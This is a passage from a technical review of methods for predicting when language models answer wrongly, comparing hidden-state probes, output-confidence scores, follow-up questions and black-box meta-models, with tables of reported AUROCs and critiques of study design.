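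The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which is the gap there would be if, for example, the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly and the probe 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama 3-8B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

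P(True) was the best external score in every case, and Llama's gap was small because of it. The probe beat Llama's other two external scores by much more. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends partly on how well the available prompts draw it out, and a better external score could shrink the gap. The gap could also widen with a better internal score, and Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

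In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 random answers were wrong. In 9%, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random score would put the right answer first one time in five when there are only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, though almost never when there are hundreds.

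Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy modestly. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest probability raised it to 22.3%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, so the probe missed many right answers that the models produced. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

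### More plausible falsehoods

Servedio and colleagues found a weaker signal when they made true and false sentences harder to tell apart. Many of Azaria and Mitchell's false sentences were absurd, such as one about a zebra that flies, because a program had filled in the blanks at random. Servedio and colleagues built a new set in which each false sentence was about as probable to the model as the true one. They kept only facts for which the true version was also among the more probable ones, as a rough sign that the model had learned them. The best average accuracy fell from 83% to 77% for Llama 2-7B and from 71% to 65% for OPT-6.7B.

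They then tested answers the models wrote themselves. Each model answered each trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right about half the time. The classifier's average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, and adjusting the threshold didn't improve it.

This result looks very different from the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues reported on the same collection of trivia questions. One likely reason is that Servedio and colleagues selected questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones, which removed most of the differences in difficulty. A probe could therefore no longer succeed by recognising easy questions. But they also used older models, took the hidden state at the last token, and tested on questions from websites that the classifier hadn't trained on. Each of these choices could have lowered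 the result, so it doesn't show that hidden states lack information about correctness. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did separate right from wrong answers to the same question, after being trained specifically to do so.

### Confident misconceptions

Output scores measure how strongly a model favours an answer, so they should fail when training has taught it to favour a wrong one. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They gave each model right and wrong answers to the same questions and trained probes to tell the two apart.

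In a comparison on four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while scores based on the models' outputs had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. These output scores were P(True), the spread of the token probabilities, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. On more ordinary questions, the difference between the probes and the output scores almost disappeared. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-7B, with a simple score based on hidden states in the last column.

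| Questions | P(True) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| Factual claims (FEVER) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Misconceptions produce this pattern because they can make a model score a wrong answer above the right one. For example, a model might give "Sydney" a P(True) of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" only 0.6. If P(True) misranks about half of all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, its AUROC is about 0.5, however high the scores are. Semantic entropy fails for a similar reason. When a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, the entropy is low even though the answer is wrong. The probe doesn't have this problem because its training labels come from the dataset, not from the model's own outputs.

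Those labels also give the probe an advantage over the output scores. A probe might learn how the model represents popular myths, which would work well on TruthfulQA without being a general test of truth. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler shortcuts. A probe that used only the length of the answer had an AUROC of 0.54, and the full probe still reached 0.926 on reworded answers that it hadn't trained on, but neither check rules out a probe that recognises myths. The experiment also used answers supplied by people, so it doesn't directly measure how well a probe predicts the model's own errors.

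The researchers found that the probe itself can be very simple. They reduce each hidden state to a few numbers that vary most closely with the labels, and find the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones. If a new answer is at distance d₁ from the first average and d₂ from the second, its score is

exp(−d₁) / ( exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) )

This did as well as logistic regression. Between two and eight numbers per answer were enough, and using 32 made the results worse. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.78 with 25 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. When trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, such a probe needs far fewer labels than the meta-models for accurate image classifiers, which rarely made the errors those meta-models had to learn from.

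### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe would take less work to use if it could be trained once for every task. Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes transfer this way by training one on each of ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but on a new task the probe rarely did better than the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, a score that needs no training.

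Their measure of transfer was also generous. If a probe's AUROC on a new dataset was below 0.5, they subtracted it from 1, to allow for a signal pointing the opposite way. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 would count as 0.8, although anyone who relied on it would mostly trust the wrong answers. Cho and colleagues did get AUROCs below 0.5, between 0.18 and 0.47, when they applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored above 0.97.

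The exceptions in Orgad and colleagues' tests were tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred fairly well among three sets of factual questions and among three common-sense tasks. The researchers conclude that a language model has several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, rather than a single signal for truth. They couldn't explain some results, such as why probes trained on trivia worked on mathematics but probes trained on mathematics didn't work on trivia.

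Training probes on several datasets helps. Cho and colleagues' probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the science, claims and common-sense questions. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one left out, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five models trained to follow instructions. Mistral-7B improved from 0.39 to 0.81. Three GPT-2 models hardly improved, but they were older, smaller and not trained to follow instructions, so the cause is unclear.

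Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, found a similar pattern with probes that use only the hidden state before the answer. They tested Gemma 3-4B on nine collections of medical questions and five collections of questions whose answers appear in a given passage. When they tested a probe on a new collection of the same kind, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.56 for medicine and from 0.76 to 0.71 for passages. Training on several collections and keeping only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.81. Probes trained on one kind of task and tested on the other did no better than guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.49 in the two directions.

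### Recalling an association or giving a true answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Texts often mention Barack Obama together with Chicago. That association can lead a model to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but also wrongly that he was born there. If the model uses the same association in both cases, its hidden states may be similar.

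The researchers therefore divide wrong answers into two kinds. Associated hallucinations depend on a strong link with the subject, such as a wrong birthplace for Obama. Unassociated hallucinations lack that link, such as a random city given as the birthplace of someone who hardly appears in the training data. To sort them, the researchers stop the later parts of the model from using the subject's tokens and measure how much the answer probabilities change. If the change is larger than the average for right answers, they classify the error as associated.

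They then trained separate probes to distinguish right answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B. Subject popularity is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
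| Probe, attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every method worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Page views alone, which require no access to the model, separated unassociated errors from right answers almost as well as the probes did. A probe with a high AUROC on factual questions may therefore mostly be recognising obscure subjects. As on TruthfulQA, hidden states added the most where the output failed. The output was useless for detecting associated errors, while the last-token probe did better than guessing, but not by enough to rely on.

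Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but a larger share for popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, which makes them more likely to encounter the errors that probes miss.

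This result follows partly from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as associated if the model relies on the subject's name as much as it does for right answers, so some similarity between the two is inevitable. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements, but point out that disturbing other parts of the computation, such as the hidden states of the subject's name, also affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways. Orgad and colleagues' results offer some independent support, since their probes also had trouble detecting errors that a model makes consistently. However, Cheang and colleagues took the last-token hidden state only from the final layer, and an earlier layer might have worked better.

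The same difference appeared when the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions instead of giving wrong answers. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

These results seem to conflict with Cho and colleagues' AUROC of 0.92 for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are also strong associations. The errors on TruthfulQA may be less varied. Popular myths may have enough in common for a probe to recognise them, while a wrong birthplace and a wrong father's name may share little beyond a link to the subject. That would also explain why probes trained only on TruthfulQA did so poorly on other questions.

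## How much hidden states add once the output has been used

A correctness probe with a high AUROC may only be recovering information already in the token probabilities. CANARY's distance score overlapped heavily with the softmax score, and the overlap is also large in language models. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models. Scores computed from the output could not recover the remaining signal.

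The most direct measurement so far comes from two models answering cybersecurity questions. Hidden states added between 0.002 and 0.06 to the AUROC of a meta-model that already used the output, and the largest of these gains shrank when the researchers improved the output-based part of the meta-model.

### Comparing a probe with the output, or adding it

Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and its output score is high for 75 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.75. Consider three possible probes. The first always gives the same result as the output score. The second is equally accurate, but its mistakes are independent of the output score's. The third flags 20 of the 25 wrong answers that have a high output score, and nothing else.

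| Probe | AUROC alone | AUROC with the output | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the output | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Flags only confident errors | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The probe that does worst alone adds the most, because it catches errors that the output misses. A probe's own AUROC therefore can't show its added value. If S is the information from the output and H is the hidden state,

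added value = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Many studies report AUROC(H) − AUROC(S) instead, which is −0.15 for the third probe. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explained the problem with this kind of comparison for probes that predict grammar. If a hidden state contained a word's part of speech only in the unusual cases where the word itself doesn't determine it, the hidden state would score worse than the word, even though it contains exactly what the word lacks. Their solution is to train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and hidden state together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's.

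In the ordinary comparison, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model. Adding each layer to the baseline instead showed that only the information already available from the word had faded, while the rest lasted into deeper layers.

### Five blocks of visible information

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) applied this method to failure prediction. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and two kinds of cybersecurity question.

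In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its identifier in ATT&CK or CWE, two public catalogues. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that is in neither the prompt nor the catalogues. This rule catches invented identifiers but misses real ones given for the wrong technique or weakness. For example, if the question is about cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and the model writes CWE-89, a different weakness, the answer counts as right. Errors were rare, at 8% of Qwen's answers and 4% of Llama's.

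In the more conventional multiple-choice task, each model picks one of four options, and the answer is wrong if it differs from the reference. Both models got about 18% to 19% of these questions wrong.

Li and colleagues divided the visible information into five blocks. The last two columns give the AUROC of each block alone for Qwen.

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice | AUROC, recall | AUROC, multiple choice |
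|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | the identifiers | the letter chosen | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Surface form | length, layout, number of identifiers | option lengths, shared words | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Text | the full response | the chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| Token scores and repeated samples | token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | probabilities of the four letters, agreement between samples | 0.802 | 0.826 |
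| Prompt | the question and type of task | the question and all options | 0.646 | 0.578 |

They combined the blocks by stacking, which works in two steps. First, a separate logistic regression turns each block into a score, s₁ to s₅. A second logistic regression then gives each score a weight and adds them up:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅ + b

To add hidden states, the researchers train another logistic regression on them and include its score as a sixth term. They refit the weights but keep the other five scores unchanged, so any difference in AUROC comes from the added score.

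Chen and colleagues trained their class probes and meta-model on the same images. Li and colleagues avoided that weakness by fitting the block predictors on one part of the training data and scoring the other part with them.

The hidden states come from a single layer about 70% of the way through each model. For recall, the researchers average the states over the identifier's tokens. For multiple choice, they use the state at the answer letter.

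### The gains, and the room left for them

Hidden states improved the prediction in all four cases. The last row repeats the multiple-choice test for Llama with a fuller baseline. The final column gives the gain divided by 1 minus the baseline's AUROC.

| Model and task | Output | Hidden states | Both | Added value | 95% interval | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 | 14% |
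| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 0.0264 to 0.0515 | 17% |

Hidden states alone predicted errors much better in the recall task than in multiple choice, but adding them to a predictor that already used the output helped far less in recall. For Qwen, they raised the recall AUROC by 0.0016, so the predictor ranked the right answer above the wrong one in fewer than two more of every 1,000 pairs. In multiple choice, the gain was 29 pairs per 1,000.

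The recall baseline had an AUROC of 0.9889, so a perfect meta-model could have added only 0.0111. Most of the baseline's success came from the identifiers. The researchers kept all answers to the same prompt together when they split the data, but an identifier could still appear in both training and test answers. A predictor could therefore learn which identifiers the model tends to invent and recognise them in the test answers.

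To limit this, Li and colleagues also split the identifiers into five groups and tested on each group in turn, with the labels and hidden states restricted to that group. The baseline's AUROC fell to 0.809 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.0285, about the same as in multiple choice. This setup changes the prediction task as well as the split, so they don't treat it as a clean test on unseen identifiers. Still, the result suggests that the tiny gain in the main recall test depended on how much the baseline could learn from repeated identifiers.

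Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is what simple inputs can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The distance between them is the headroom, and Garg gives a reason to look at the share of it recovered as well as the raw gain. In one experiment, Garg used the hidden states of small neural networks that combined the results of several scientific studies to predict the studies' total precision. When the data changed, the gain in the share of variance explained from adding hidden states to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain doesn't by itself show that the representation was worse.

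By this standard, Li and colleagues' two tasks differ less than they do in raw gains. Hidden states closed 14% of the remaining distance to an AUROC of 1 in recall and 16% to 24% in multiple choice. If the highest attainable AUROC is below 1, hidden states closed a larger share of the attainable distance.

The raw gain still matters to someone using the predictions, though. Closing 14% of a very small gap prevents few mistakes and may not justify the work of storing and processing hidden states.

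### A better baseline, a smaller gain

Llama's multiple-choice gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 because the original baseline contained the text of the chosen option but not the full response. Qwen's gain fell only from 0.0289 to 0.0277 because it usually answered with a single letter. Llama typically wrote almost 900 characters of explanation. For Llama, adding the full response raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.022, but raised that of the meta-model with hidden states by only 0.001. Most of the useful information in the explanation was therefore already available from the hidden states, and a third of their apparent contribution could have come from reading the text.

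The gain from adding hidden states might shrink further with a better method of analyzing the output text. Li and colleagues represented text by its words and word fragments, which can capture phrases such as "not sure" but not whether an explanation makes sense. They list other text encoders and semantic entropy among the output methods still to test.

Hidden states add more when the baseline is weaker. Removing token scores and repeated samples lowered Qwen's multiple-choice baseline from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the final meta-model's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A large gain can therefore reflect a poor baseline. The weakened baseline is also unrealistic, because anyone with access to a model's hidden states can compute its token probabilities too.

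Unlike token scores, repeated samples require running the model several times. Li and colleagues removed both at once, so their experiment doesn't measure what hidden states would add for a user who has the token scores but can't do the extra runs. That is probably the most common situation in which a probe would be useful.

A combined baseline can also do worse than its best single block. For Qwen, the block of token scores and repeated samples had an AUROC of 0.826 alone, slightly above the 0.820 of all five blocks together. Measured against that one block, the final meta-model's gain is 0.023 instead of 0.029. Li and colleagues allowed the combined baseline to fall at most 0.02 below any single block. They then tested whether the gain from hidden states was reliably larger than 0.02, since a smaller gain might only make up for a permitted loss. Only Llama's multiple-choice result passed,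 and it did so with either version of the baseline. Qwen's narrowly failed because its interval starts at 0.0189.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a smaller study, shows how much the measured gain can depend on the baseline. It predicts whether a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems, which is related to correctness but not the same. Adding hidden states to a combined baseline raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. But a predictor fitted only to the model's entropy (how spread out its token probabilities are), which was part of that baseline, reached 0.727. Hidden states therefore add 0.045 over entropy alone, compared with 0.067 over the combined baseline. With only 135 families of problems, even the larger gain had an interval that included zero, from −0.001 to 0.137. Li and colleagues could detect much smaller gains because they had 1,750 multiple-choice questions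 and more than 8,600 recall answers for Qwen.

### One subject, one layer

The study covers one subject, cybersecurity, and two models of similar size, run at reduced numerical precision. Its recall task is unusual because correctness depends so heavily on whether an identifier exists. In ordinary factual questions, the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another, so knowing which answer the model gave should be much less useful for predicting whether it is correct.

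Using a fixed layer could understate how useful hidden states are, since the best layer varies between models and tasks. Li and colleagues chose the layer in advance to keep the comparison fair across models, but they didn't test whether another layer or a combination of layers would add more.

Of the methods tested for using the chosen layer, plain logistic regression did best on Qwen's multiple-choice questions. Boosted trees gave a gain of 0.023, and a small neural network gave 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero. In the recall task, most alternatives changed the gain by less than 0.001.

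Hidden states added more when the researchers turned each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue, fed the statement to Qwen and used the resulting hidden state. This raised the AUROC of hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, and the gain from adding them to the output from 0.0016 to 0.0043, almost two-fifths of the improvement still possible. But about 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data, so the probe may have memorised many of them. The method also requires running the model again on the statements.

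Li and colleagues measured only ranking, not whether hidden states improve calibration or decisions at a fixed threshold. For reasoning models, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also reports a gain from adding a probe's score to text features, a result discussed in a later section.

### Facts and refusals in small models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with features of the question rather than features of the model's output. The probes use the hidden state just before the model starts its answer, so they could be detecting that the question is hard, which may also be clear from its wording.

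Kazei built a set of 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events that happened after the models' training. Without the obscure facts, a probe could succeed by using dates to tell famous old facts from recent events. The baselines used each question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy at predicting correct answers was 2.4 percentage points above the best baseline on all questions, 3.0 points above it on questions about older facts, and 2.5 points below it on obscure facts alone. All three differences are within the variation between test splits. The probe was more useful for telling refusals from wrong answers, where it beat the baseline by 7.4 points. The model's hidden state must already reflect whether it is about to refuse, but whether its answer is right also depends on facts outside the model.

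On two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe's advantage over the question features varied by model. It was 25 and 21 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B reached only 6 points on PopQA. Llama refused far more often, and refusals counted as failures, but excluding them still left margins of 21 and 18 points. Kazei suspects that Llama's training caused the difference, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, but no experiment isolated this cause.

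Kazei calculated these margins by subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's and never combined the probe with the baseline, so they don't measure how much the probe adds. A probe that complements the question features could add more than its margin suggests. The baselines also left out the token probabilities, so Llama's 25-point margin doesn't show how much a hidden state adds to the output. But Kazei compared the probe's best result from 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe.

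### Probes on generated code

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), Miglani, Chadha and colleagues compared probes with output confidence on programming problems. Most of their models are diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. An answer counts as correct if the program passes its tests. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they compared only attempts at the same problem.

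For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a score based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities and 0.798 for another confidence score, computed with the answer masked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes token by token, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the probability of the program.

The probe was responding to more than programming style. When the researchers made small changes that broke some programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", the probe still separated working from broken versions with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. But the output can contain the same information about correctness, so this result doesn't show that hidden states add to it.

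The comparison is too small to show which score is better. The DiffuCoder result comes from 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the researchers chose the probe's layer by its test results, which favours the probe. They also didn't combine the scores, so Qwen2.5-Coder's probe could still add something to the output. In Li and colleagues' study, adding hidden states to the output improved the recall predictions, even though hidden states alone did worse than the output alone.

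*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven language models and also found that simple confidence scores from the output detected false content better than probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. The probes' remaining advantage was that they can give a warning before the model writes anything, while an output score requires at least one token.

### Choosing answers along a single direction

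In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported a very large advantage for hidden states. For each of fifty multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the right answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction, d. They then scored each new answer by the dot product d · h, where h is the answer's hidden state, and picked the answer with the highest score.

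On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 29% to 80%, the largest gain in the study. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on ARC-Challenge was 0.693 with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities.

The method failed on answers the model wrote itself. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question five times and used the direction from ARC-Challenge to choose among the answers. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from always taking the model's most likely answer. Perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. They blame the difference in format, since they built the direction from short, tidy answers and applied it to longer sentences. They didn't test a direction built from the model's own answers.

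The multiple-choice results also depended on a weak baseline, which scored each answer by the average probability of its tokens after the question, without showing the model the other options. An answer could therefore lose because of its wording, even if the model would have chosen it from a list. The direction, by contrast, was trained on fifty labelled questions. The comparisons never combined the direction with the output score, so the direction's large advantage doesn't measure how much it would add to that score.

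## Predicting success from behaviour alone

Only someone who runs a language model on their own hardware can read its hidden states. Most people use the strongest models through a paid interface that returns text and sometimes token probabilities, so they can only build black-box meta-models. They may lose little accuracy as a result. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, predicted errors from a model's replies to follow-up questions and outperformed a simple probe on hidden states in 12 of 21 comparisons. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one language model on the graded answers of eight others and found that it could also predict the errors of models outside that group.

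### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues let a model answer a question and then ask it about 50 yes-or-no questions. They wrote nine themselves, including "Are you sure?", "Would you change your answer?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?". An OpenAI model wrote the other 40, most of which have no bearing on the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?".

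Each follow-up question qⱼ goes to the model separately, after the original question x and the model's answer a. The feature is the probability that the model replies "yes" rather than "no":

zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

Two more features are the model's confidence before and after it sees its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also use the probabilities of the options as features. A logistic regression turns the features into a confidence score.

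The regression can use untruthful replies as long as they vary with correctness. Suppose a model replies "yes" to "Are you sure?" with probability 0.95 after right answers and 0.85 after wrong ones. The model usually says "yes" in both cases, but the regression can use the difference in probability. When unrelated sentences, such as one about rain on a window, replaced the questions, the replies still provided some information about correctness, though usually less.

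The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of a linear predictor that uses the hidden state at the last token. No hidden states are available for GPT-4o mini.

| Questions | Llama 3-8B, hidden state | Llama 3-8B, follow-ups | Llama 3-70B, hidden state | Llama 3-70B, follow-ups | GPT-4o mini, follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 0.652 | 0.948 | 0.712 | 0.953 | 0.678 |
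| Reading passages (SQuAD) | 0.699 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 0.711 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.901 | 0.778 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.891 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.700 |
| Hallucinations (HaluEval) | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.653 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Hate speech (DHate) | 0.978 | 0.858 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.748 |

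The follow-up questions predicted success far better than probing did on the two datasets with free-form answers, but far worse on hate speech. Part of the advantage probably comes from a weak baseline, because Sam and colleagues didn't probe at the exact answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues got their best results.

Answering a follow-up question also makes the model process the original question and answer again, and this extra computation can bring out information that a linear predictor couldn't extract from a single hidden state. One question was often enough to show this. On Natural Questions, "Do you think your answer is correct?" alone gave an AUROC of 0.850 for Llama 3-8B, and the remaining features added 0.10.

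Someone with white-box access could ask the same questions, but Sam and colleagues didn't measure how much adding hidden states to the replies would improve the predictions.

The results were weaker for the closed models, the ones that need a black-box method. Across the seven datasets, the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, semantic entropy and the agreement between ten sampled answers both did slightly better than the follow-up questions. The follow-up questions had a clearer lead on mathematics and programming problems. For GPT-4o mini, their AUROC was 0.73 on school mathematics and 0.79 on programming contests, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 0.56 on either.

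### When the interface hides the probabilities

The strongest closed models may no longer return the token probabilities that this method uses. A developer's post from January 2026, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting them from GPT-5.1 only after switching its reasoning off. A later thread on the same forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that otherwise appears, saying that reasoning models don't support them. According to OpenAI, users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can in some of its smaller models. If the earlier rule still applies, Astra and Sol return no token probabilities. Anthropic offers an interface that imitates OpenAI's, but its compatibility page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.

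A user can still estimate each probability by asking the question several times and counting the replies. When Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. They also proved that, with n graded answers and k samples per question, the error in the regression's weights shrinks in proportion to

1/√n + √n/k

The second term disappears only if k, the number of samples per question, grows faster than √n, so someone who collects four times as many graded answers should more than double k. Even with 50 questions and only ten samples of each, every new answer requires 500 extra replies, and a training set of 1,000 answers requires half a million.

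The physics-shortcut test in *Confidence Without Cause* gives a rough idea of how much a user loses without token probabilities. A check using only the text of two replies had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for entropy and 0.76 for a hidden-state probe. Another language model acting as judge did no better than guessing.

### A second network for the same picture

A black-box meta-model can predict success from the input alone. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) trains a second image classifier to look at a picture and predict whether the base network will classify it correctly. It needs only a record of the base network's right and wrong answers on a held-out set, whereas the black-box meta-models in the IBM experiment needed their base network's output probabilities for every new image. MetaErr can therefore give a warning before the base network runs.

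The base network is a GoogLeNet and the second network a ResNet-50. For each held-out image i, the mark mᵢ is 1 if the base network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second network outputs a probability pᵢ and learns by minimising the average of

−[ mᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

If the base network gets an image wrong, a prediction of 0.9 costs 2.30 and a prediction of 0.2 costs only 0.22.

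This design can catch confident errors that the softmax score misses. Suppose a network reads a mirrored 2 as a 5 with a probability of 0.95. That probability doesn't indicate that the digit is mirrored, but a second network trained on the first one's failures on mirrored digits can learn to predict the error. In Totakura and Chakraborty's examples, MetaErr predicted errors on mirrored digits and on pictures with several digits. The disadvantage is that the second network doesn't receive the base network's answer. When an image falls near the border between two classes, that answer can depend on chance details of the base network's training, which the softmax score reflects directly.

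The main results can't show how well this works, because some are impossible. Totakura and Chakraborty deliberately trained weak base networks, with accuracies of 64.1% on CIFAR-10, 23.2% on CIFAR-100 and 19.6% on house numbers. They ranked the test images by confidence and measured the base network's accuracy on the top 10%, 20% and so on. On CIFAR-10, the base network gets 6,408 of 10,000 test images right, so its accuracy on the top 7,000 can be at most 6,408/7,000, or 91.5%. The table compares the published accuracies, in percent, with this limit.

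| Dataset and share accepted | Highest possible | Softmax score | MetaErr | MetaErr and softmax averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 71.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 77.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 46.3 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| House numbers, 40% | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 51.2 |

MetaErr matches the limit in every row, which would make it an almost perfect predictor of errors after five passes through its training data. The average of MetaErr and the softmax score exceeds the limit, as do two of the rival methods at some points on CIFAR-100. Exceeding the limit is impossible, so the evaluation must contain a mistake. The paper's claim that MetaErr and the softmax score complement each other relies on the impossible results for their average.

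Another reason for doubt is that predicting the house-number network's success might require little more than recognising the digit 1. About 19.6% of the test images in that dataset show a 1, so a network that always answered "1" would be as accurate as this one.

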